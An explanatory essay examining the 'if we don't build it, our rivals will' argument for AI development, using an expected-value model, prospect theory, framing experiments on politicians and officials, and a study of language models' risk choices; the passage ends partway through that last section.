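# "If we don't build it, our rivals will": loss-framed arguments and their effect on AI decisions

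## What the argument claims and how to test it

People who decide to build, fund or sell powerful artificial intelligence often defend the decision by saying that a competitor would go ahead anyway. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. He made this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He made it while recognizing that AI could be harmful, and most of the essay is about its dangers. He also argued that even if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on.

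The rival-will-build argument is that we should build or sell a technology because a rival will do so whether or not we do. "We" can be a company, a ministry or a whole country, and the rival changes accordingly. The rivals in Amodei's essay are other companies and foreign states. The technology is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Many who make the argument also call the situation a race, meaning a competition in which being first, or ahead, brings a large and lasting advantage. Whether AI is such a competition is disputed.

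### The four claims

The argument sounds like a single observation about somebody else's plans. It needs four claims:

1. The rival will build it even if we abstain.
2. The rival having it, or having it first, would be bad.
3. Our building it makes that less likely or less harmful.
4. The risks of our building it are smaller than the harm avoided.

The argument works only if all four claims hold. If the rival would also abstain, there is nothing to prevent, and if the rival's success would do no harm, there is no reason to prevent it. If our own programme doesn't change the rival's prospects, we have taken on the danger for no benefit. And if our programme is more dangerous than the rival, we should abstain even if we are right about the rival.

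Claim 1 needs a date by which the rival would build the technology. Borretti's *On Inevitability* objects that "inevitable" can refer to any time in the future, which lets people move from "someone will build this eventually" to "so we should build it today". The evidence about rivals' intentions is also weaker than the rhetoric. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an analysis that places the real race to AGI among companies based mainly in the United States. This evidence counts against the picture of two states racing each other, but less against claim 1 itself, because a country can build a technology steadily without racing for it.

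How much claim 2 matters depends on what a lead in AI can do. In the strongest version, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead large enough for complete world domination. Advocates of racing seldom use the term, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out, but their case often relies on the idea. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first would be enough. A system that could overwhelm a country with today's AI might not overwhelm one whose AI is only a step behind, and a trailing state can steal the model or sabotage the data centre. If they are right, a rival's lead could still do harm, but ordinary harm is easier to outweigh than subjugation. Where the rival is another company in the same country, claim 2 instead needs some reason to think that the other company would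 be more careless or would put the technology to worse use.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, think claim 3 often fails because knowledge about AI leaks to competitors. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. OpenAI's speed may therefore have helped DeepSeek. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories, capital and skills that nobody can copy from a paper.

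Few people state claim 4 as baldly as Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers to weigh against the risk of moving too slowly: the country that races may lose, the race may set off a war, and people may lose control of the AI.

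### The basic calculation

A single comparison can hold most of this. If we abstain, the rival gets the technology with probability *r*, at a cost *L* to us. If we build, the rival still gets it with probability *q*, and our haste causes a disaster of cost *D* with probability *d*. Leaving the technology's other benefits aside, building is better when

(*r* − *q*) × *L* > *d* × *D*

The left side is the expected harm that building avoids, and the right side is the expected harm that it adds. Claim 1 amounts to a high *r*, claim 2 to a large *L*, and claim 3 to a *q* well below *r*. Claim 4 is the inequality. (If building would make the rival's success less harmful, rather than less likely, *L* should be smaller on the building side. The simple formula leaves that out.)

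Now set *L* = 100, *D* = 400, *q* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.1, and vary only the chance that the rival builds if we don't.

| *r* | Harm avoided, (*r* − *q*) × *L* | Harm added, *d* × *D* | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | Build |
| 0.8 | 40 | 40 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 20 | 40 | Abstain |

The technology is equally dangerous in every row. The answer depends on *r*, which is a guess about what other people would do in a situation that has not arisen. Two officials could agree on how dangerous the technology is, how bad a rival's success would be and how much a crash programme would help, and still disagree about whether to build it, because one puts *r* at 0.9 and the other at 0.6.

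The value of *q* weakens the most fatalistic form of the argument. At *r* = 0.9, raising *q* from 0.4 to 0.5 is enough to eliminate the advantage of building. Insisting that the rival will get the technology whatever we do raises both *q* and *r*, and when both reach 1 the left side is zero. "It's coming anyway" is therefore a reason to build only if our building would still change who has the technology, when they get it, or how much harm it does.

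Four times *L* is a modest value for *D* if the disaster is human extinction, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest may be substantially worse than domination by an adversary. With *D* at 10,000 and *r* at 0.9, building is the better choice only if *d* is below 0.005, or one chance in 200. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a game-theory model, in which pausing serves each state's own interest once states believe that losing control would be harmful enough.

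Defenders of building can fairly answer that a rival who is racing brings much of the danger with or without us, so *d* should include only the risk that we add, which may be small. But *L* falls on us, while *D* may fall on everybody, including people who had no say. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, objects to people using the importance of winning to justify imposing very serious harms on others. It also distinguishes a situation where many people are building AI as fast as they can from one where building fast is their best selfish strategy. The justification requires the incentives of the second situation, and people may be building fast only because they have misjudged those incentives.

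### A loss and a loss frame

*L* stands for a real prospective loss. If a hostile state would use superior AI to coerce its neighbours, they would suffer however anyone described the situation beforehand. A loss frame, by contrast, is a description of a choice that presents the outcomes as losses relative to a reference point, the state of affairs from which a person counts gains and losses.

Anthropic, in a paper on two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, wrote that "our present task is largely to avoid squandering our advantage". The reference point there is today's American lead, so even a tie would be a loss. If the reference point were a world in which both countries had comparable systems, the same lead would be a gain. American politicians have used both framings. Among the examples Arbel and Tokson collect, the White House promises "broad economic and military benefits"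 in its AI Action Plan to whoever has the largest AI ecosystem, and Senator Chuck Schumer warns that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere.

Changing the reference point doesn't change how the options compare. With *r* = 0.6 again and today's position scored as zero, abstaining has an expected value of −60 and building has −80 (−40 for the rival's remaining chance and −40 for the risk of disaster). If we instead score the world in which the rival has the technology as zero, every outcome rises by 100, so abstaining is worth 40 and building 20. Both values now look like gains, but abstaining is still better by 20.

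So if people choose differently under the two descriptions, which psychologists call a framing effect, the calculation cannot be the reason. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, predicts that people often will choose differently, because those who see themselves as losing take gambles they would otherwise refuse. But describing a real danger as a loss is accurate, so a speech full of the language of loss is, by itself, weak evidence that its author reasoned badly.

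### A guess that can make itself true

The calculation treats *r* as a fixed fact about the rival, but *r* may depend partly on what we do. Arbel and Tokson describe this mechanism as a security dilemma, a term from international relations. Each state's defensive investment looks threatening to the other, so the other invests too, and both end up less secure.

Suppose *r* is 0.6, so abstaining is better, but our government mistakenly estimates it at 0.9 and starts a crash programme. The rival sees the programme, decides it must respond, and commits itself. A year later *r* has risen to 0.9, building is now the better choice, and the officials who made the original estimate seem to have been right. The rival's later behaviour can't be used to test that estimate, because the estimate helped to cause the behaviour.

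Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is a real risk. In 2025, they saw no race to AGI under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. They argue that a country that holds back makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. They take no position on what to do about an opponent that is certain to race, because they think no real opponent is certain to do so.

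Amodei would disagree with that last step. Restraint lowers *r* only if the rival can see it, believes it and prefers to match it. Amodei sees no meaningful way to enforce a halt and doubts that authoritarian states could be persuaded. He proposes instead to slow them by denying them chips and chip-making machines through export controls (government limits on selling goods abroad). Democracies could then use the time gained to build more carefully. By proposing this, he concedes that the case for haste weakens as the rival slows down.

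### Whether "someone else will do it" is an excuse

A correct estimate of *r* would not settle whether the builder is to blame. *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, a 1975 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, discusses a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else would take the job if the scientist refused it. Glover found this excuse hard to accept, because a hired killer could use it too, but also hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

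Glover did judge acts by their consequences. His main answer is that the scientist has probably overlooked some. Someone who refuses the job can look for more useful work, which the person who takes it instead might not have done. A refusal on principle also slightly changes what colleagues regard as respectable, and it lets the scientist campaign against the research without looking hypocritical. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover called these effects spirals. The self-fulfilling guess about a rival works the same way.

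Glover argues that when harm builds up by degrees, each contributor is responsible for a share of it, however small. He imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The following week, their consciences trouble them, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. A lab that defends itself by saying that its own work hardly affects the overall pace of AI is in much the same position as the bandits in the second week.

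Glover admitted that the wider consequences will not always favour refusal. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospect of work might be right to accept the job. Bernard Williams, another philosopher, had objected to settling such questions by outcomes alone. In his example, a traveller finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives and can save nineteen by shooting one. Williams thought it far from obvious that the traveller should agree, because what a person does matters as well as what happens. He also thought that people who treat their own revulsion as just one more bad outcome to weigh lose their integrity. Glover replied that this keeps one's own hands clean while other people probably suffer for it.

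The two disagree about the traveller, but neither would excuse the scientist just because another candidate is waiting. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* observes that people mostly make this excuse when they would lose something by declining or gain something by going ahead. A lab's founders and investors usually have both motives.

### Questions for each case

A person who builds out of fear of a rival may be facing a real danger, working from bad information, protecting an interest, or reacting to how someone framed the choice. These can look the same from the outside, but asking five questions about each decision helps to tell them apart.

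- What was the reference point? A lead already in hand, parity, and a world without the technology make different outcomes look like losses.
- What did the people deciding believe about the rival? This is their *r*, and it often has to come from memoranda and speeches, since few of them wrote down a number.
- What was true? A wide gap between belief and fact suggests poor information, though the gap may have suited somebody. For decisions about AI that are still unfolding, the answer is often only partly available.
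- Which options did they drop? Arbel and Tokson argue that thinking in terms of a race pushes out safety agreements and pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. An option that officials examined and rejected tells a different story from one that nobody raised.
- What did the choice cost, and who paid? The bill includes money and accidents, and also whatever the rival did in response.

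## What experiments show about choices framed as losses

Changing the reference point doesn't change how building compares with abstaining, but it often changes what people choose. Kahneman and Tversky showed this in *Prospect Theory* (1979) with simple questions about imaginary money. Most economists at the time assumed that people value the final states a choice might leave them in, weight each value by its probability, and pick the option with the highest total. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people instead value changes from a reference point, and give outcomes weights that differ from their probabilities.

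### The two formulas

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on the theory. They recruited 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. For the median student, the value *v* of a gain or loss *x* was

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains

*v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses

where ^ means "to the power of". The exponent, being below 1, produces diminishing sensitivity: each further unit matters a little less than the one before. A gain of 50 is worth 31.3 and a gain of 100 only 57.5, which is less than twice as much. The 2.25 is loss aversion. It makes a loss of 100 worth −129.5, so it hurts more than twice as much as the same gain pleases. The raw answers show the same thing. Before the median student would accept an even chance of losing $100, the other side of the bet had to pay $202.

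The second formula turns a stated probability *p* into a decision weight:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*c* / (*p*^*c* + (1 − *p*)^*c*)^(1/*c*)

Here *c* is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For losses, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 11%, a 50% chance 45% and a 90% chance 77%. People give small chances too much weight and large ones too little.

### A lead counted from two starting points

Suppose a country has a technological lead worth 100 points. It can sign an agreement that will certainly halve the lead, or it can refuse and start a crash programme with an even chance of keeping the whole lead or losing all of it. Either way, its expected lead is 50 points.

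An official who counts from zero sees a choice between a sure gain of 50 and an even chance of gaining 100, while one who counts from today's lead sees the same choice as a sure loss of 50 or an even chance of losing 100.

| Counted from | Sure option | Gamble | Predicted choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 31.3 | 0.421 × 57.5 = 24.2 | Agreement |
| 100 | −70.4 | 0.454 × −129.5 = −58.8 | Crash programme |

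It is tempting to say that loss aversion drives the second official to gamble, but it can't, because both options are losses and the 2.25 multiplies both. If we take it out, the values are −31.3 and −26.1, and the gamble is still ahead. Diminishing sensitivity does the work. Having lost 50 points, the official minds the next 50 less, so a sure loss of 50 feels more than half as bad as a loss of 100. That alone would bring the gamble to −64.7, already better than −70.4. Underweighting the even chance brings it the rest of the way to −58.8. (Tversky and Kahneman trace this to diminishing sensitivity too, since people notice a change in probability less when it is far from both impossibility and certainty.)

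Loss aversion matters when a gamble mixes gains and losses, and it makes people cautious about such gambles. Under the theory, an even chance of gaining or losing 100 points is worth 24.2 − 58.8 = −34.6 to a country at parity, so the country should decline.

Kahneman and Tversky had run almost the same test as the one in the table. They asked 70 people to imagine receiving 1,000 and then choosing between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more, and 84% took the sure gain. Another 68 people imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% took the gamble. Counting the money they started with, both groups were choosing between a certain 1,500 and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

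The least developed part of the theory is how people come to have a particular reference point. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) wrote that it is usually the state a person has got used to, but that expectations, social norms or ambitions, realistic or not, can also set it. Their example is a bettor who has lost $140 by the last race of the day. If he still measures his results against the money he had that morning, a long shot looks like a chance to break even, and bets on long shots are most popular in the last race. By the same logic, we would expect a government that still measures its position against a lead it has lost to take risks to regain that lead that it would refuse if it had accepted its new position.

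### The disease problem

The same 1981 paper contains the best-known framing experiment. Tversky and Kahneman told students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia that the United States was preparing for "an unusual Asian disease" expected to kill 600 people, and asked them to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

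| Group | Sure option | Gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved | "200 people will be saved": 72% | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 that none are: 28% |
| Deaths | "400 people will die": 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 that 600 die: 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people are saved, 400 die, so the two rows appear to offer the same programmes. But support for the gamble was 50 percentage points higher when the outcomes were described as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

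The result shows inconsistency, but not which group was wrong, and Tversky and Kahneman said that it isn't obvious which preference to give up. Another problem in the paper is stronger evidence of error, because the frame leads people to choose a bet that is worse whatever happens. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Nearly three-quarters made both of these choices, which together amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down add up to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When 86 other people were shown the combined bets, all of them picked the better one. In a version of the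 original problem with smaller sums and real payouts, 60% still chose the inferior pair.

### When a loss frame makes people cautious

People do not always gamble when a choice is framed as a loss. A sure loss of 5 and a 5% chance of losing 100 have the same expected loss, as before, but under the theory the sure loss has a value of −9.3 and the gamble has a value of 0.111 × −129.5 = −14.4. The theory therefore predicts that people will take the sure loss, much as they buy insurance.

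The students' answers fit this pattern. To escape a 5% chance of losing $100, the median student would give up $8, more than the average loss of $5. To escape a 50% chance of the same loss, the median student would give up only $42, less than the average loss of $50. When the probability of loss was 10% or less, 80% of the answers were cautious. When it was 50% or more, 87% favoured the gamble. For gambles of this kind, the median parameters imply that people switch from caution to gambling at a probability of roughly one in four.

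The rival-will-build argument usually involves both kinds of loss, since the rival's success is a likely loss if we abstain and disaster is an unlikely one if we build. In the earlier case, the rival's success is a loss of 100 and a disaster is a loss of 400. Building cuts the rival's chance of success from 90% to 40% but adds a 10% chance of disaster. Assuming for simplicity that the disaster and the rival's success never happen together, the expected loss is 90 from abstaining and 80 from building, so building is better.

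Prospect theory predicts the opposite choice, abstaining, even though neither option offers a gain. It values abstaining at 0.775 × −129.5, or about −100. For building, the 1992 version of the theory weights the worst outcome first, giving the 10% chance of losing 400 a weight of 0.170. The loss of 100 then gets the weight of a 50% chance minus that 0.170, or 0.454 − 0.170 = 0.284. The total for building is about −111, worse than abstaining.

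Small changes to the description undo this.

| What the official believes | Abstain | Build | Predicted choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival 90% likely if we abstain; disaster 10% likely | −100 | −111 | Abstain |
| Rival certain if we abstain; disaster 10% likely | −129 | −111 | Build |
| Rival 90% likely if we abstain; disaster ignored | −100 | −51 | Build |

Raising the chance that rivals will build it from 90% to certainty adds only 10 points to the expected loss from abstaining, but 29 points to how bad it feels. So "they will certainly build it" should persuade far more people than "they will very probably build it", even though the evidence seldom supports the stronger wording. The last row matters because Tversky and Kahneman warned that their formula breaks down near the ends of the scale, where people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it. Someone who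 puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a thousand might therefore be terrified of it or never think about it, and the theory doesn't predict which.

DeKay and Garge (2023), in *Probabilities and the risky-choice framing effect*, found evidence that the framing effect is largest at middle probabilities and smaller at low and high ones. This is another reason to doubt that the disease problem's 50-point swing would carry over to a decision about an unlikely catastrophe.

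### How well the findings replicate

*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports the Many Labs project, which retested 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten findings replicated consistently, including the disease problem, which was reworded to remove "Asian" and to name the country where the study was run instead of the United States. Across the project, results differed little between laboratory and online participants, or between the United States and other countries.

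In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 gambles to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. When they pooled the countries, 94% of the individual results replicated, as did 12 of the 13 comparisons between pairs of gambles on which Kahneman and Tversky had based prospect theory. However, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

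The weakest finding was the reflection effect, the switch in attitude to risk when gains become losses. It replicated in 73% of the tests across countries, while every other effect, including framing, replicated in all 19 countries. All the failures came from three pairs of gambles with chances of 25% or less. In one of those pairs, people had no clear preference about either the gains or the losses, so there was no preference to reverse. When the losses were certain or highly likely, the switch appeared in every country. The evidence that people gamble to avoid a probable loss is therefore much firmer than the evidence about small chances, which a prediction about catastrophe would need.

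An Italian study, *How does decision-making change during challenging times?*, is harder to reconcile with the other findings. In its samples, which came from periods of great uncertainty, the preference for gambling over a sure loss largely disappeared. People favoured certainty for losses as well as gains, more so than Italians of similar ages in Ruggeri and colleagues' data. The study compared separate samples, so something other than the uncertainty may explain the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a sense of crisis makes people reckless.

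Most participants in these experiments are students and online volunteers answering questions with small or hypothetical stakes. Researchers have also tested politicians and military officers, but in far smaller numbers.

### Is loss aversion real?

David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018) that losses weigh more than gains in some contexts but not as a general rule, and that gains sometimes weigh as much or more. They also argued that much of the classic evidence has another explanation. People who refuse to trade away a mug they have just been given may dread losing it, or they may prefer to leave things as they are. If keeping the mug also means doing nothing, the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

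*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates of the size of loss aversion from 150 articles. On average, losses weighed 1.955 times as much as gains, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Few features of the studies' designs made much difference to the average, which counts against the view that loss aversion depends entirely on context.

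The size of loss aversion is less settled than that narrow range suggests. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares the result with two earlier meta-analyses. One, of 17 studies of financial lotteries, estimated it at 1.31. The other, of 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands, estimated it at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. An average is also a weak guide to how loss-averse any one person is, and it doesn't rule out Gal and Rucker's point about inertia. Ruggeri and colleagues say their replication can't settle whether a bias towards the status quo explains the results better than loss aversion.

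Inertia and fear of loss can lead to different decisions about AI. A lab that is already training a larger model will tend to carry on out of inertia, even without fear of loss. A government with no programme would have to overcome inertia to start one, so if it starts one because a rival might get ahead, fear of loss is the more natural explanation. Neither case depends on whether the loss-aversion coefficient is 2.25 or 1.31, since it cancels out whenever all the options are losses.

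### Do the two descriptions say the same thing?

A more serious objection to the disease problem is that the two groups may have understood the programmes differently. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which makes the sure option better than the gamble. If "400 people will die" likewise means at least 400, the sure option is worse than the gamble, so it is sensible to choose the sure option under the first wording and the gamble under the second. In Mandel's experiments, the framing effect disappeared when the options gave exact numbers. The decision researchers Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson replied in December 2013, after Mandel's paper had appeared online, with new data in which the effect persisted even when the options included the word "exactly".

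Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, holds that people choose by the gist of the options and make little use of the numbers. In the lives-saved version, the gist is a choice between saving some people and perhaps saving none, and saving some is better. In the version about deaths, it is a choice between some people dying and perhaps nobody dying, and nobody dying is better. Fuzzy-trace theory and prospect theory make different predictions if the experimenter deletes the part of the gamble in which nobody is saved. In prospect theory, an outcome of zero has no value, so deleting it should change nothing. In fuzzy-trace theory, deleting it removes the contrast between some and none, so the effect should disappear.

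DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly from Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested 81 variants of the problem on 906 online participants and 521 students. In the standard version, the sure option mentions only the people saved in one frame and only the people who die in the other. They found that adding or removing such information can amplify, eliminate or reverse the usual pattern. Prospect theory's formulas do not predict these changes.

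But wording doesn't fully explain framing effects. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the earlier study with 1,697 people chosen to resemble the American population. Of these, 477 chose between options that spelled out every outcome, compared with only 97 in the earlier study, and they still showed a framing effect. A poster by DeKay (2024) compares fuzzy-trace theory with the idea that people pick whichever option's wording sounds more positive. Both predicted choices well, but the frame still affected choices after the statistical models allowed for either one.

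Arguments about AI races tend to have the mismatched form. "We will lose our lead" mentions what restraint gives up but not what it keeps, just as "400 people will die" omits the 200 who live. Describing both should therefore weaken the framing effect without removing it. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), reviewing research on framing in general, similarly argue that its effects are powerful but not inevitable, because we can always reframe an issue for ourselves.

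### Is following the frame a mistake?

A listener may learn something from which of two logically equivalent descriptions a speaker chooses. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue that framing effects need not be irrational, both for this reason and because people may have no settled preference for the frame to distort. An adviser who says "we are about to lose our lead" rather than "we would still have half of it" may be signalling that having the lead is normal, or that half a lead is not enough. A minister who trusts the adviser has some reason to respond to that signal. This reason is weaker when the adviser works for a company that sells the technology, since the choice of words may then reveal only what the company wants.

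Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1981 that reversals of preference are not necessarily irrational, because looking for other ways to frame a problem takes effort that may not be worthwhile. That is a reasonable excuse for a shopper, but hardly for a government that has months to decide and staff who can look for other framings.

Economists still have no agreed way to tell a mistaken risky choice from an unusual taste for risk. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three methods: looking for specific misunderstandings, asking people how confident they are in their choices, and checking whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is plainly wrong. When applied to the same kind of experiment, the methods identified different choices as mistakes. Since they disagree even about gambles with known odds and cash prizes, we can't conclude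 that a government's judgement was distorted just because it chose the riskier option after hearing that it was about to lose.

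## Whether officials and the public react the same way to rivals

Researchers have put gambles and invented crises to politicians, officers and intelligence agents. Most of these groups were roughly as easy to sway through framing as everyone else, though the samples are small. Unlike the students and online volunteers in most framing experiments, ministers and generals are practised at risky decisions, can call on advisers, and were selected by an electorate or a promotion board. If these differences made them immune to framing, the laboratory results would be of little use for explaining decisions about AI.

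### Politicians

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the disease problem to 154 serving members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to 1,557 citizens of the same countries. The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* list the share of each group that chose the gamble:

| Group | Outcomes described as lives saved | Outcomes described as deaths | Difference |
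| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All politicians (154) | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
| All citizens (1,557) | 36% | 71% | 35 points |
| Belgian politicians (82) | 41% | 83% | 42 points |
| Canadian politicians (43) | 34% | 79% | 45 points |
| Israeli politicians (29) | 53% | 69% | 16 points |

The politicians were at least as sensitive to the wording as the citizens, and somewhat more willing to take the gamble overall. The smaller effect in Israel could easily be chance, because only 29 Israeli members took part. The politicians who volunteered also didn't perfectly represent their parliaments. Conservatives held 54% of the seats in Canada's House of Commons but made up only a third of the Canadian members interviewed.

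Linde and Vis (2016), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, tested Dutch members of parliament with standard gambles for real rewards and with invented political dilemmas. The politicians departed from standard economic theory in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. Vis and Stolwijk, in *In 'A League of Their Own?'*, explain that the politicians' attitude to risk changed between gains and losses much as students' did, but that they distorted probabilities less. If that is right, exaggerating "the rival will very probably build it" into "the rival will certainly build it" should sway politicians less than other people, because the extra force of certainty comes from distorting probabilities.

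An older experiment, by Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero (2007), gave a similar answer. Framing effects didn't disappear among elected politicians, although *How politicians make decisions under risk* describes them as more rational than student subjects. Vis and Stolwijk also summarise a meta-analysis by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer of experiments that researchers had run on both elites and ordinary people. It turned up little evidence of a gap. (When the elite samples are small, failing to find a difference is not the same as showing that there isn't one.)

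Linde and Vis also asked what politicians count as a loss, and votes appeared to matter more than policy. Ministers may therefore be willing to gamble on AI when they expect to lose the next election and be cautious when they are popular, whether their country's AI industry is ahead of its rivals or behind.

### Officers and intelligence agents

Roblyer (2009), in *When Do Their Casualties Count?*, asked 187 American military officers and defence civilians whether they would support an airstrike in an imaginary war. Each participant read that American forces were winning or losing, that the target was minor or important, and that the strike put 5 or 30 civilians at risk. Across the whole sample, whether American forces were winning or losing did not clearly affect support. But when the target was important and 30 civilians were at risk, 75% supported the strike if their side was losing, compared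 with 54% if it was winning.

I would not put much weight on that

 comparison alone, because it comes from fewer than 60 people, and on a scale that also measured how certain they were, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Many participants also failed to absorb the frame. Only 78% could say afterwards whether their side had been winning or losing, while 96% remembered the civilian estimate.

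A more serious problem with reading this as a framing effect is that Roblyer's groups read about different wars, whereas the two groups in the disease problem read about identical outcomes. A losing army may need an important target more than a winning one does. The same ambiguity applies to AI, since a country that has fallen behind may have good reasons to accept risks that the leading country would refuse.

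Roblyer also looked for the pattern outside the laboratory, in Israeli military operations between September 2000 and December 2006. Roblyer used the deadliness and location of Palestinian attacks to infer whether Israeli officials felt they were losing, and the results fitted the theory. But deadly attacks can also provoke harsher responses by causing anger or creating more targets, without changing attitudes to risk.

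The most worrying result comes from a study of intelligence agents, *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*. Valerie Reyna, one of the psychologists behind fuzzy-trace theory, and three colleagues gave agents, students and other adults 30 problems in gain and loss versions. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their answers. Reyna argues that experience teaches people to rely on the gist of a situation, which usually helps but makes them more vulnerable to misleading descriptions. In support of this, an experimental change based on the theory made the students look as biased as the agents. Only 36 agents took part, all from one federal agency, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making*.

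### Experiments that mention a rival

None of those experiments involved a rival's technology. The political scientist Michael Horowitz came closer with two survey experiments on the American public, reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). People became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they thought other countries or armed groups were developing them.

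This shows that rivals matter to people, but not that a loss frame distorts their judgement. News that a rival is building a weapon is evidence for claim 1, and in the basic calculation, raising *r* strengthens the case for building. To isolate the effect of framing, an experimenter would have to hold the rival's behaviour constant and change only the description.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) comes closer to that test. In 2018, they surveyed 2,000 Americans, some of whom first read a message about competition between the United States and China. One version appealed to national advantage, another warned that an arms race could lead to war, and a third appealed to common humanity. Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and whether it should work hard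 to cooperate with China on the dangers.

On average, people weakly agreed with both proposals, and their answers to one barely predicted their answers to the other. Only the warning about war had much effect, reducing support for military investment. The nationalist message did little, possibly because the question about investment already mentioned falling behind China, so even people who had read no message saw the loss frame before answering.

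Berejikian and Zwald isolated the effect of wording more cleanly, though their study was not about AI. They asked members of the public about crises in which one country tries to deter another from attacking an ally. Rewording the descriptions of the military options' possible outcomes changed how much risk people would accept and how willing they were to escalate.

The two experiments on rival technology were run before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, when few Americans had used anything like today's AI. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 400 registered American voters and about 120 AI experts and found that the voters were more inclined to slow AI down. They did not test whether a warning about China would change anyone's mind. Neither Horowitz nor Zhang and Dafoe tested officials, and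 the experiments on officials did not involve rival technology. Applying this evidence to a minister deciding about AI therefore means combining the two sets of experiments.

### Language models in a crisis

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, ran framing experiments on language models instead of people. Payne gave five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seven invented decisions, each in a gain version and a loss version, and ran each version 25 times per model. The options were a certain half-point, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two points, so all three had the same expected value. Payne scored the safe option 0, the middle option 1 and the riskiest option 2. The last column below shows the average change in that score across the five models, and a positive number means they chose riskier options in the loss version.

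| Scenario | Safe choice, gain version | Safe choice, loss version | Change in risk score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Championship match | 89% | 8% | +1.67 |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% | +0.43 |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% | +0.32 |
| Border dispute, in French | 40% | 25% | +0.19 |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% | −0.03 |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% | −0.04 |
| Career change | 42% | 87% | −0.51 |

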